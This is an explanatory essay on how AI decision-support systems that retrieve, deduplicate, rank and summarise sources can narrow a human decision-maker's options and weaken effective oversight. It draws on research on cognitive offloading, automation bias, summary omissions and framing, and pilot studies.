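# Cognitive offloading and the narrowing of human decision space when AI systems synthesise data

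## The stages of a decision and where AI enters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide. Armies, hospitals and government offices use such systems partly because no one can read all the records these organisations hold. Suppose an officer has to respond to a column of vehicles moving towards a town at night. Several thousand reports are relevant, including intercepted calls, drone images, patrol notes and residents' social media posts. She has read none of them. A system has merged them into a ranked list of three options: strike the column on the road, block the bridge ahead of it, or pull her own unit back. Each option comes with a confidence score and a line of reasons. She has eight minutes, and nothing happens until she picks one. How much of the decision is hers depends on what happened to the reports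 before she saw the list and on what she does with it.

### Handing work to something outside the head

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as physical action that changes what a task demands of the mind, so that the task takes less mental effort. Its examples include tilting the head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Writing a shopping list is also offloading, as is leaving a parcel by the front door so as not to forget it.

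Offloading is mostly sensible. In one laboratory task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, while remembering that certain circles belong on a different side. They get about 50 to 60% of those special circles right from memory, and 90 to 100% if they spend a few seconds setting themselves reminders. The officer benefits even more from her list. Nobody can read several thousand reports in eight minutes, so without it she would base her decision on the handful she happened to open.

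People are less good at judging when to offload. When researchers awarded fewer points for circle-task answers that used reminders, participants still set reminders too often to maximise their scores. In key points reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert attribute the choice to offload partly to people's opinions of their own abilities, which can be wrong. The evidence for this influence is mixed. *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) found that people who underrated their memory did not offload more often than others. Offloading also exposes people to errors they may never notice. In three experiments, researchers secretly altered information that participants had stored externally. Participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the inserted items as genuine.

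The psychologists' term "cognitive offloading" fits the officer slightly awkwardly, because she never had the contents of her list in her head, as someone writing a shopping list does. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the term broadly enough to cover her situation. Writing about doctors, Greengrass counts it as cognitive offloading when AI takes over recall, synthesis, detection or ranking. If the clinician also stops judging whether the output is accurate, well supported and right for the case, Greengrass calls that metacognitive offloading. The officer has no choice about offloading the ranking, but she can still ask whether it is good enough.

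### Four stages, and where the person usually sits

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the officer's case, acquisition covers the sensors, the databases and whatever rule determines which reports the system pulls in. Analysis combines five sightings into one column of vehicles and estimates its size and direction. Selection covers drawing up the options, ranking them and choosing one. In the last stage, a crew fires or an engineer closes the bridge.

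Data synthesis means selecting, merging, ranking and summarising many sources to form one picture. It belongs mainly to the acquisition and analysis stages. Both are over by the time the officer looks at her screen, and the software has also completed part of the selection stage.

The model allows a different degree of automation at each stage. For selection, the three researchers used a ten-step scale, which runs from a machine that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the person. A machine that cuts the alternatives down to a few is on the third step, so the officer's system ranks low for selection. But the same system may have done nearly all of the acquisition and analysis, and a single autonomy score would hide that.

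The phrase "human in the loop" usually means that a person must act or approve before the output takes effect. It describes only selection, or the moment before execution. For example, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classes a system as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and prioritise selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to select. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) says this category is also called "human in the loop", and explains that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A weapon could therefore do all of the searching and identifying and still count as "human in the loop".

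Civilian law has a similar but weaker emphasis. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Monitoring could cover the earlier stages, but people can interpret or reverse an output only after the system has produced it.

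In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would prefer to drop the phrase "human in the loop" for most systems now in use. A typical definition requires only human input "at some level", which they consider close to meaningless. They trace the phrase to remote control, where sensors send readings to a person, the person sends instructions back to the machine, and the sensors pick up the result. Decision systems have no such return path. The officer's choice is not routinely reported back to the patrols and residents whose reports fed the list. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish this control loop from an information loop, as in "I'll keep you in the loop", where the person is kept informed but not expected to act. Their argument is conceptual, and they call for field studies of what people in these posts actually do. But it suggests better questions than whether a human is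 involved, including what the person can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect.

People can be involved in a decision before its final stage. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes a "human-near-the-loop" role with continuous influence over framing, thresholds and intent, alongside the more familiar approval role. For example, the officer might rule in advance that the system must show her any report of civilians, however low its confidence score. Annett does not test this design.

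### What the officer can consider and what she can change

A decision space is the set of options a decision-maker considers, together with the facts and criteria she uses to compare them. The officer's decision space contains three options, a few lines of reasons and whatever standard produced the ranking. She could also wait for daylight, but that option is outside her decision space unless she thinks of it herself.

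The decision space can shrink even when every option remains. If one patrol reported that families were riding in the rear vehicles and the summary left this out, she would still see the same three options but would compare them without that fact. Preparation can also enlarge the space. Tired and alone with the raw reports, she might have thought only of striking the column. Any claim about narrowing therefore needs a baseline, and the conclusion may depend on whether that baseline is everything in the sources or what she would have considered unaided.

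Annett uses the term for what commanders do to an enemy when they filter information and sequence options so that the enemy's responses become predictable. The worry is that an army's decision-support software may unintentionally do much the same to its own officers.

The officer has full formal control, which is the recognised right to approve, change or reject an outcome. Effective control is the ability to change the outcome for one's own reasons, which takes information, time and skill as well as the right. She could change the outcome by picking the third option on a whim, but she would have no reason based on the situation for choosing it.

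Economists drew this line long before the current systems existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and model a superior who can always overrule a subordinate. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed subordinate suggests, which is worth on average a fraction α of B, where α measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

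E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own effort to learn.

The term (1 − E)·e is the share of cases in which the subordinate really decides. As an invented example, if the officer knows enough to choose for herself in 10% of cases and the system has a recommendation in 95%, the system's recommendation settles about 86% of cases, even though her right to refuse is unchanged. How well she does depends on α. Before subtracting effort, she gets 87% of the best possible result if α is 0.9, and 53% if it is 0.5.

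Rubber-stamping is rational in this model, because a superior who overrules a proposal without knowing enough to judge it will probably pick something worse. Overload, urgency and late involvement make it more common. Aghion and Tirole mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. The officer with her eight minutes is in a similar position.

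Aghion and Tirole's model fits software imperfectly. Its subordinate has private interests, such as a career. A ranking system has none, so α has to represent how closely the system's criteria match the officer's aims. The subordinate also knows either everything relevant or nothing, so the model cannot represent a confident recommendation based on a false report, which is the case most people worry about.

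More recent work on oversight describes what an overseer needs besides the right to decide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a relevant difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. The paper excludes "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. A list of three ways to attack the same wrongly identified convoy would be close to a set of pseudo-options. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical obstacles, including the effort an intervention takes and the harm caused by delay. If the officer may open the underlying reports but would need two hours to go through them, in practice she cannot check the list.

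Control of this kind comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Biased or distorted sensing is enough to break the cycle. The officer may mean to protect the townspeople, give a clear order and see her crews obey it exactly, and still fail because her picture of the situation was wrong.

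### The claim and its four links

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that preparation of this sort takes decisions away from people. The memo is about the American military and tools such as its Maven targeting software. As these systems take over data synthesis and the drafting of recommendations, it says, operators may leave more and more of the thinking to the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that this handover "narrows the decision space before the human enters it". They add that a feedback loop could follow: as the systems improve, people's own judgement may count for less and less, although a person still has formal control.

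Rosen and Anderson-Samways state the narrowing as a fact, and present the transfer of reasoning and the feedback loop as possibilities. They measure none of the three. They don't count what a system left out, compare officers with and without a system, or track the same people over time. That is normal for a short policy memo, but the evidence for these claims has to come from elsewhere.

The order of events is also unclear. In the passage just quoted, operators hand over their reasoning, and this narrows the decision space. Earlier in the memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the systems themselves structure the space, without any handover. The earlier account fits the phrase "before the human enters it" better, because the officer cannot hand over her reasoning about a list she has not seen. Both accounts can be true if her headquarters has got used to asking for ranked lists instead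 of reports over the years.

It helps to break the claim into four links, each of which researchers can test separately.

1. Synthesis removes or reframes material. To test this, compare the summary with its sources and see what is missing or altered. No decision-maker need be present.
2. People choose differently because of it. Here the test is to give similar people the same case, some with the sources and some with the prepared version, and compare their choices.
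3. People stop checking. Plant an error in the output and count how many catch it, or record how often they open the sources. Psychologists study part of this as automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants.
4. Reliance grows over time. This takes months or years of following the same people and institutions, preferably with some periods in which the system is switched off.

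Each link can occur without the next. A system may discard 99% of the officer's reports without changing her choice, because most of them repeated one another. She may check every line against its source and still lean towards the option listed first. She may stop checking altogether, and her reliance on the system may then stay the same for the next ten years. A later link can also occur without an earlier one, since people may fail to check a summary that omits nothing important. An experiment showing that summaries omit information is therefore weak evidence that officers have stopped thinking. Surveys that find officers trust the system also provide little evidence about what their summaries omit.

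The four links together also don't establish whether the officer decides badly. If the three options on her screen are better than any she would have found in eight minutes, she may lose much of her effective control, but the town may still be safer as a result.

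## What is lost when AI condenses many sources

The patrol's sighting of families in the rear vehicles can affect the officer's choice only if it gets through every step between the database and her screen. The steps vary by system but usually include retrieving reports, removing duplicates, reconciling contradictions between them, ranking, summarising and proposing options.

### From the database to the screen

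*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how retrieval works in a research agent, a language model that searches for material and writes a report on it. A search returns the titles, addresses and short extracts of the top few results. The agent opens some in full, adds them to a pool of evidence and writes its report from that pool. It never reads anything that ranks below the cut-off. The patrol filed its sighting as a routine vehicle check, so a search for armed convoys might rank it 60th. If the system stops at 50, the information about the families is lost before the agent starts writing. The officer cannot tell, because the list of sources shows only what the system opened.

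Next, the software removes duplicates. It groups reports that seem to describe the same event, usually because their similarity score passes a threshold, and keeps one from each group. This saves the officer a lot of reading. But the patrol's report may differ from a drone report only in mentioning the families, and the software may keep the drone report. The number of witnesses can also be lost. Forty people who each saw the column are much better evidence than one post that 39 others copied, yet both can end up as a single entry.

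Leaving the duplicates in causes a different problem. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 freely downloadable models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. Most models favoured a government agency's table over one from a social media user, but all 13 preferred the social media table when it appeared twice under the same user's name. The extra copy caused the change, since the models still favoured the agency when a single copy named two users as separate sources. These models are at least a generation old and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. Even so, the researchers advise against deleting duplicates without regard to who supplied them.

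Some of the remaining reports will contradict one another. For example, the drone operator saw no civilians, but the patrol saw several families. A system may follow a fixed rule, such as trusting the newest report, or use whatever weighting a language model learned in training. Either way, the summary can omit the rejected version, and the officer learns of the dispute only if the summary mentions it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The engine had accurately repeated a joke from a forum thread it retrieved, and nothing in the answer suggested that the advice might be wrong.

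Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how often reports pass over such disputes. They took 100 contested questions, gave three models web pages that disagreed, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. They then split the reports into single claims and counted those that at least one page supported and at least one contradicted. A claim that acknowledges both sides should not be counted, because every page then supports part of it. Between 50% and 56% of claims were counted, and telling the models to hedge or to point out conflicts changed the figure by less than two percentage points. The method probably overstates the problem, because a report that gives one side's view in one sentence and the other's in the next has both sentences counted against it, though a reader would find it balanced. The three models, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, were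 also fairly small.

Ranking orders the surviving facts by a score, which might combine how recent a report is, how reliable its source is and how closely it matches the question. It deletes nothing, but facts that don't fit in the available space stay out of sight. The officer sees the order but rarely the weights used to calculate the score. If the patrol's sighting has a confidence score of 0.4, it may sit below 30 better-supported facts about engine types and road speeds. The order of material within a document also matters. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that about 6% of summaries were clearly more similar to the opening third of their source than to the middle third.

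The summarising step turns all this into a few lines. A length limit forces most of the cuts, and the model's training largely determines what is cut. The families might become "possible non-combatants", or be left out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a missing fact leaves no words in the summary for anyone to check. Readers can at least see an invented fact and doubt it.

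Last, the system proposes options based on the summary, a statement of aims and perhaps a stock of standard responses. It leaves out any option it doesn't generate or doesn't score in the top three. If the stock has no entry for sending a scout to look again, the officer won't see that option, and she can't tell from three plausible choices that a fourth is missing. Benchmarks for research agents mostly end with the written report, so there is much less data on this step than on summarising.

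### A ceiling on the reader

Coverage is the share of relevant facts or good options in the sources that survives into what the person sees. Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the patrol's fact has a 95% chance of getting through retrieval, 90% through the removal of duplicates, 90% through reconciliation and 95% through ranking and summarising, where each figure assumes that it survived the steps before. Its chance of reaching the officer is then

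0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

The numbers are invented, but each would look respectable if its step were tested alone. If the right choice depends on this fact, and she would choose wrongly without it, she will be right on at most 73% of such nights, however well she reasons. The same limit applies if the steps lose the right option and she doesn't think of it herself. Guessing at random among three options whenever the fact is missing would raise the limit to 82%. Studying the summary more carefully doesn't help. To do better, she has to go back to the sources, or someone has to improve one of the steps.

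Many decisions depend on more than one fact. If a decision-maker needs three facts, and each independently has a 73% chance of appearing in the AI's summary, she will get all three only 39% of the time. If all three come from the same patrol report, the summary will tend to include or omit them together, so the chance of getting all three will be closer to 73%.

An average of 73% can also arise in two very different ways. Losses may be random, with each fact equally likely to be dropped and a different sort of fact missing each night. Adding a second system with independent errors would then raise the chance that at least one of the two includes a given fact to 93%. Alternatively, the system may keep nearly everything about vehicles and nearly always drop single sightings of civilians. Running it again, or buying another system with the same bias, would recover almost none of those sightings.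 The officer may also come to believe that columns like this one seldom carry families, because her summaries hardly ever mention any.

### How much goes missing

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent measurement of how much of a topic AI-written reports cover. It starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links up to three steps away, and turns each link into an item that a thorough report on the subject might cover. This gives 44,102 items across 144 research questions. The AI agents being tested see only the question, and another model marks which items their reports cover. The overall score is √(B × D), where B (breadth) measures coverage of the topic's main directions and D (depth) measures how far the report follows chains of related facts. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, with 57%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49% and GPT-5.6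 Sol scored 48%.

Much of what lies three links from a topic is of no use to the person asking, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that readers miss 43% of what they need. The score also depends heavily on who writes the checklist. When the researchers had a different model build the questions and items for ten comparable cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 40%, compared with 57% on the original versions.

The same benchmark gives better evidence about where the losses happen. For seven models on 24 questions, Huang and colleagues also assessed the material each agent had retrieved, which separates what it never found from what it found but left out. Of the items that the retrieved material fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the report. In all seven models, items closer to the topic were more likely to survive the writing stage. Depending on the model, 66 to 90% of items one link from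 the topic survived, but only 16 to 46% of items three links away did. Favouring central material is sensible for an overview, but a decisive fact can be remote from the original question, as the families are from a question about an armed convoy.

Some of this loss comes from limits on report length and searching. When the researchers asked for about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank to roughly half their usual length, and coverage fell from 49% to 43%. More searching helps: DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45% in a set-up that made about ten searches per question and 57% in one that made 134. But its reports also grew from about 1,400 words to 7,100. The officer, who has eight minutes, would need around half an hour to read one of the longer reports.

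*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found a systematic loss of another kind.

That 2025 paper had models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who said they held a minority view than at representing the rest. A model summarising patrol reports could underrepresent an unusual report from a lone patrol in much the same way.

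AI models now invent material much less often, but they still leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on 75 answers about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions, but both left out material that the experts had included, and the models tended to leave out the same things. Omissions also outnumber inventions in AI summaries of patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 147 summaries in which they did so by 46 to 5. *LifeSearch* (2026) describes AI reports on everyday and work tasks that read fluently but lack figures, dates or edge cases that the user had asked for.

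Software is not yet good at finding these gaps. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, identical except that one summary in each pair lacked a particular fact. The best existing method they tried scored 0.64 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. It scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but only about 0.6 after they corrected for its sensitivity to rewording. Someone also has to name the fact to look for, which the officer cannot do if she has never heard of the families.

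### Changed tone and wider claims

A summary can keep a fact and still change how it comes across. Alessa and colleagues had a model label each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and defined the framing-change fraction as

φ = (summaries whose label differs from their source's) ÷ (all summaries).

The average φ across four models and two sets of texts, product reviews and news interviews, was 21.86%. Most of the changes were into or out of neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative made up 4% or less for every model. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini. All are far behind current systems, so the figure is a poor guide to what an officer would see today.

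Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, use a broader idea of framing. They count a one-sentence news summary as framed if its emphasis, omissions or wording favour one interpretation of the event. In one of their examples, the human summary reports that shops in South Africa sold donkey and goat meat as burgers, while the AI summary speaks of a "growing scandal". Three models voted on each of 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, and the researchers corrected the votes against expert labels on 320 of them:

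framing rate = 0.778 × (share voted framed) + 0.163 × (share voted not framed).

Each group's weight is the share of it that the experts considered framed. The framing rate for human summaries was 31% for health and science and about 53% for politics, and many of the larger models had higher rates in both areas. The newest systems were from the GPT-4 generation. Models with extra training on this type of news summary had lower rates, so condensing text doesn't have to produce heavy framing.

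The evidence is less clear for more recent models. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, for faithful summaries of 1,000 political news articles. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. The summary's label matched the original article's only 38 to 44% of the time, and most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the models drift towards centrist framing. But Gemini 3 Pro also labelled full articles poorly and put too many of them in the centre, so much of the apparent drift may come from its labelling errors.

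A summary can also be broader than its source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries from ten models with the original texts and looked for three changes: dropping the limits on who a result applies to, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

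Peters and Chin-Yee compared 100 medical abstracts with AI summaries of them. Twenty of the abstracts contained such a broad conclusion, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, a difference of 45 percentage points. The table gives this difference for several models, both when they were simply asked for a summary and when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
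|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |

Most of the models did worse when asked for accuracy. Newer models were mostly worse than older ones, and results varied a good deal by maker, with Claude staying closest to the originals. Repeat tests gave similar results, so the errors are systematic. Some are trivial, since even a change of tense counts as an error. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models make these errors because they overrate the credibility of sweeping statements. The tests ended in March 2025, so they don't give an error rate for current models, but they do show that a more capable generation can be worse in this respect.

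### Compared with human staff

Without the software, the officer would depend on analysts, who also leave things out and slant the rest. The useful comparison is therefore between the software and those analysts, but few studies make it directly.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions roughly as often as the articles did. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for the experts' summaries. The experts set a demanding standard, since specialists writing for colleagues have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does. The comparison also left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

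The human experts did less well on omissions. In the comparison on cancer papers, GPT-5's answers contained information missing from the experts' answers in 62 of 75 cases, and none of that information was false or distorted. Each side left out things that the other included. People are also prone to the repetition error. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological research in which hearing a claim one more time made people rate it as more accurate, whether or not it was true.

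Even where error rates are similar, a model's errors can spread more widely than an analyst's. An analyst who habitually ignores patrol reports affects one headquarters, and the analyst at the next desk may have the opposite habit. A model has the same biases wherever it is used, and different models often share them. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested came from four developers, yet they ranked types of source in much the same order. Consulting a second model may therefore add less independent judgement than consulting a second analyst. However, a developer can correct a shared fault for everyone at once. The researchers cut one small model's bias towards repeated claims by up to 79% by retraining it and adding an instruction to consider credibility.

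The officer can also ask an analyst what he left out and why. She can ask a language model the same thing, and if it still has access to the sources, it may search again and find the families. Its account of its own preferences is less dependable. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices when those sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the choices showed. An analyst may also misremember his reasons, but he has usually at least glanced at the reports he rejected, whereas the system never opened the one ranked 60th. If the system keeps a full log, investigators can later find the exact step at which the patrol's report dropped out, which is hard to do with an analyst's memory, but the officer has no time to read the log before she chooses.

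## How a prepared summary or shortlist changes what people choose

Leaving the families out of the summary matters only if it changes what the officer does. She might block the bridge whether or not she knows about them.

A prepared list can alter the officer's choice in three ways. Framing means that the description of an option changes how people value it. "Strike the column" may appeal to her more if the screen shows "armed convoy" than if it shows "31 vehicles, nine of them armed". Anchoring means that the first proposal or figure people see pulls their later estimates towards it. If the list opens with the strike and a score of 0.8, she may judge the bridge by how far it falls short of the strike. Omission means that she fails to allow for options nobody showed her, such as sending a scout. These effects need different remedies, since better wording can't restore a missing option, and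 a complete list may still have a bad proposal at the top.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of a fact. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a test in which people estimated how deadly various conditions are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, and gave an average of 13,011. Another group was asked for the same information in a different form, as the number of people who survive a heart attack for each one who dies. Their answers were equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true rate was 16,250.

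### A list with branches missing

In *Fault Trees*, the classic experiment on omission, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a diagram that sorts the reasons a car won't start into branches. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), with specific causes listed under each, and a seventh called "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

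A student who allowed for the missing branches would have moved their whole share into "all other problems". The students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures there. They gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition and 5.1% to mischief. For a tree without those three branches, "all other problems" should therefore have come to

7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%.

Students who saw that tree put it at 14.0%. The table gives this result and those for the other pruned tree and a group of professional mechanics. The last column shows how much of the necessary increase each group made.

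| Group | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | Should have been | Was | Share of increase made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students assigned the rest of the missing share to the causes still listed. They blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree, and for 43% when they saw the first pruned one. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

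The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That is a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students made 16%, but the mechanics still missed more than half of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and lay people, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. An experienced officer is therefore more likely than a novice to notice that her list is incomplete, though she will probably underestimate how much is missing.

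Psychologists disagree about why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that aren't listed. The second is ambiguity, meaning that the branches are loosely defined, so someone might count a worn-out starter motor as a battery problem. The third is credibility, meaning that people expect whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. If credibility explains much of the effect, the mistake is partly reasonable, because a short list from a competent source is some evidence that little else matters. The officer could reason in the same way about her three options, and she would be right if the system had dropped the others because they were poor, but wrong if it had dropped them because they weren't in its stock of standard responses.

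Her screen is in one respect a harder test than the pruned trees, because it has no row for "all other options" and no warning that other options may exist.

The way a list divides up its options also affects how important they seem. In *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. If the officer's system listed an air strike and an artillery strike separately, beside a single entry for the bridge, striking might seem more important only because it took up two lines.

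Gaps can also distort what people believe across many cases, as they might for an officer whose summaries rarely mention families. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared people's estimates of how often 41 causes of death occur with the coverage of those causes in two American newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on diseases. Participants thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many. With the true death rates held constant, their estimates had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each newspaper reported. People's beliefs may also influence coverage, since editors print what they think readers care about.

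### When the computer proposes first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested what people choose when software offers an answer, rather than what they notice in a fault tree on paper. Thirty airline pilots each worked through four simulated flights with storms on the planned route. Ten of them sketched new routes themselves, and the computer only calculated fuel, timing and altitude. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and as soon as the case opened, the computer also showed them a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

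In the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's proposal was poor. It ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, because the software treated the forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically.

The last group looked hardest for alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out more than one general kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask. But several went wrong when they compared the routes. They worked out the better western route, then rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast on its last third. They accepted the eastern route by default, without considering how the storms on either side of it might move. One said afterwards that he preferred the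 western route to the one he had picked.

The officer could make the same mistake by studying the bridge, finding one flaw and going back to the strike. A log of her session would show that she had considered an alternative.

The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten is weak evidence on its own. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had received no suggestion. That pilot decided on one waypoint at a time and never compared the two sides of the storm.

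The first flight gives firmer evidence that proposals influence choices. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer flew the one it calculated, compared with only two of the ten sketchers. Six sketchers stayed further from the storm. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004). Four sketchers also worked out routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

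Layton and colleagues think that calling this overreliance explains too little. A pilot who sketched a route had to zoom in on the map to choose the next leg at a particular waypoint, so he saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. A pilot given a finished route usually checked it on the national map, where it looked clear. The sketchers were more cautious because drawing a route made them look at the evidence against it, and the officer's system removes the need for that kind of work.

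The proposals also helped. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with computer routes, 19 went north. On the fourth flight there were few sensible routes, and the three groups' choices did not differ clearly.

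The poor eastern route also came from a setting that no pilot had chosen. The computer proposed going east when the limits were no turbulence and no rain, but west when they allowed light turbulence and light rain. Whoever made the strict limits the default had largely decided which route the pilots would see first. This is an example of pre-framing, which means fixing how a problem is described and which options appear before the decision-maker sees it. In the officer's case, the equivalent might be a rule that every option must stop the column before dawn.

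### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A system could show the officer where the column is, what it consists of and which reports disagree, and leave the options to her. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared this kind of help with recommendations for action. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do about it.

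Accurate information from either a status or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one. The drop in performance was especially large with command displays and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

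A likely reason is that a description leaves the person with a step to do. A pilot who reads that ice has formed on the tail must still work out a response, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there. The pilot can follow an instruction to change the flap setting without forming a view about where the ice is.

The automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that found a similar pattern. It compared lower and higher degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more within one of the four stages of a decision or takes on later stages. The analysis used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance in routine conditions (average τ of 0.51), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and the person had to take over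 (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). These problems seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, as it does when it gives the officer a ranked list of options.

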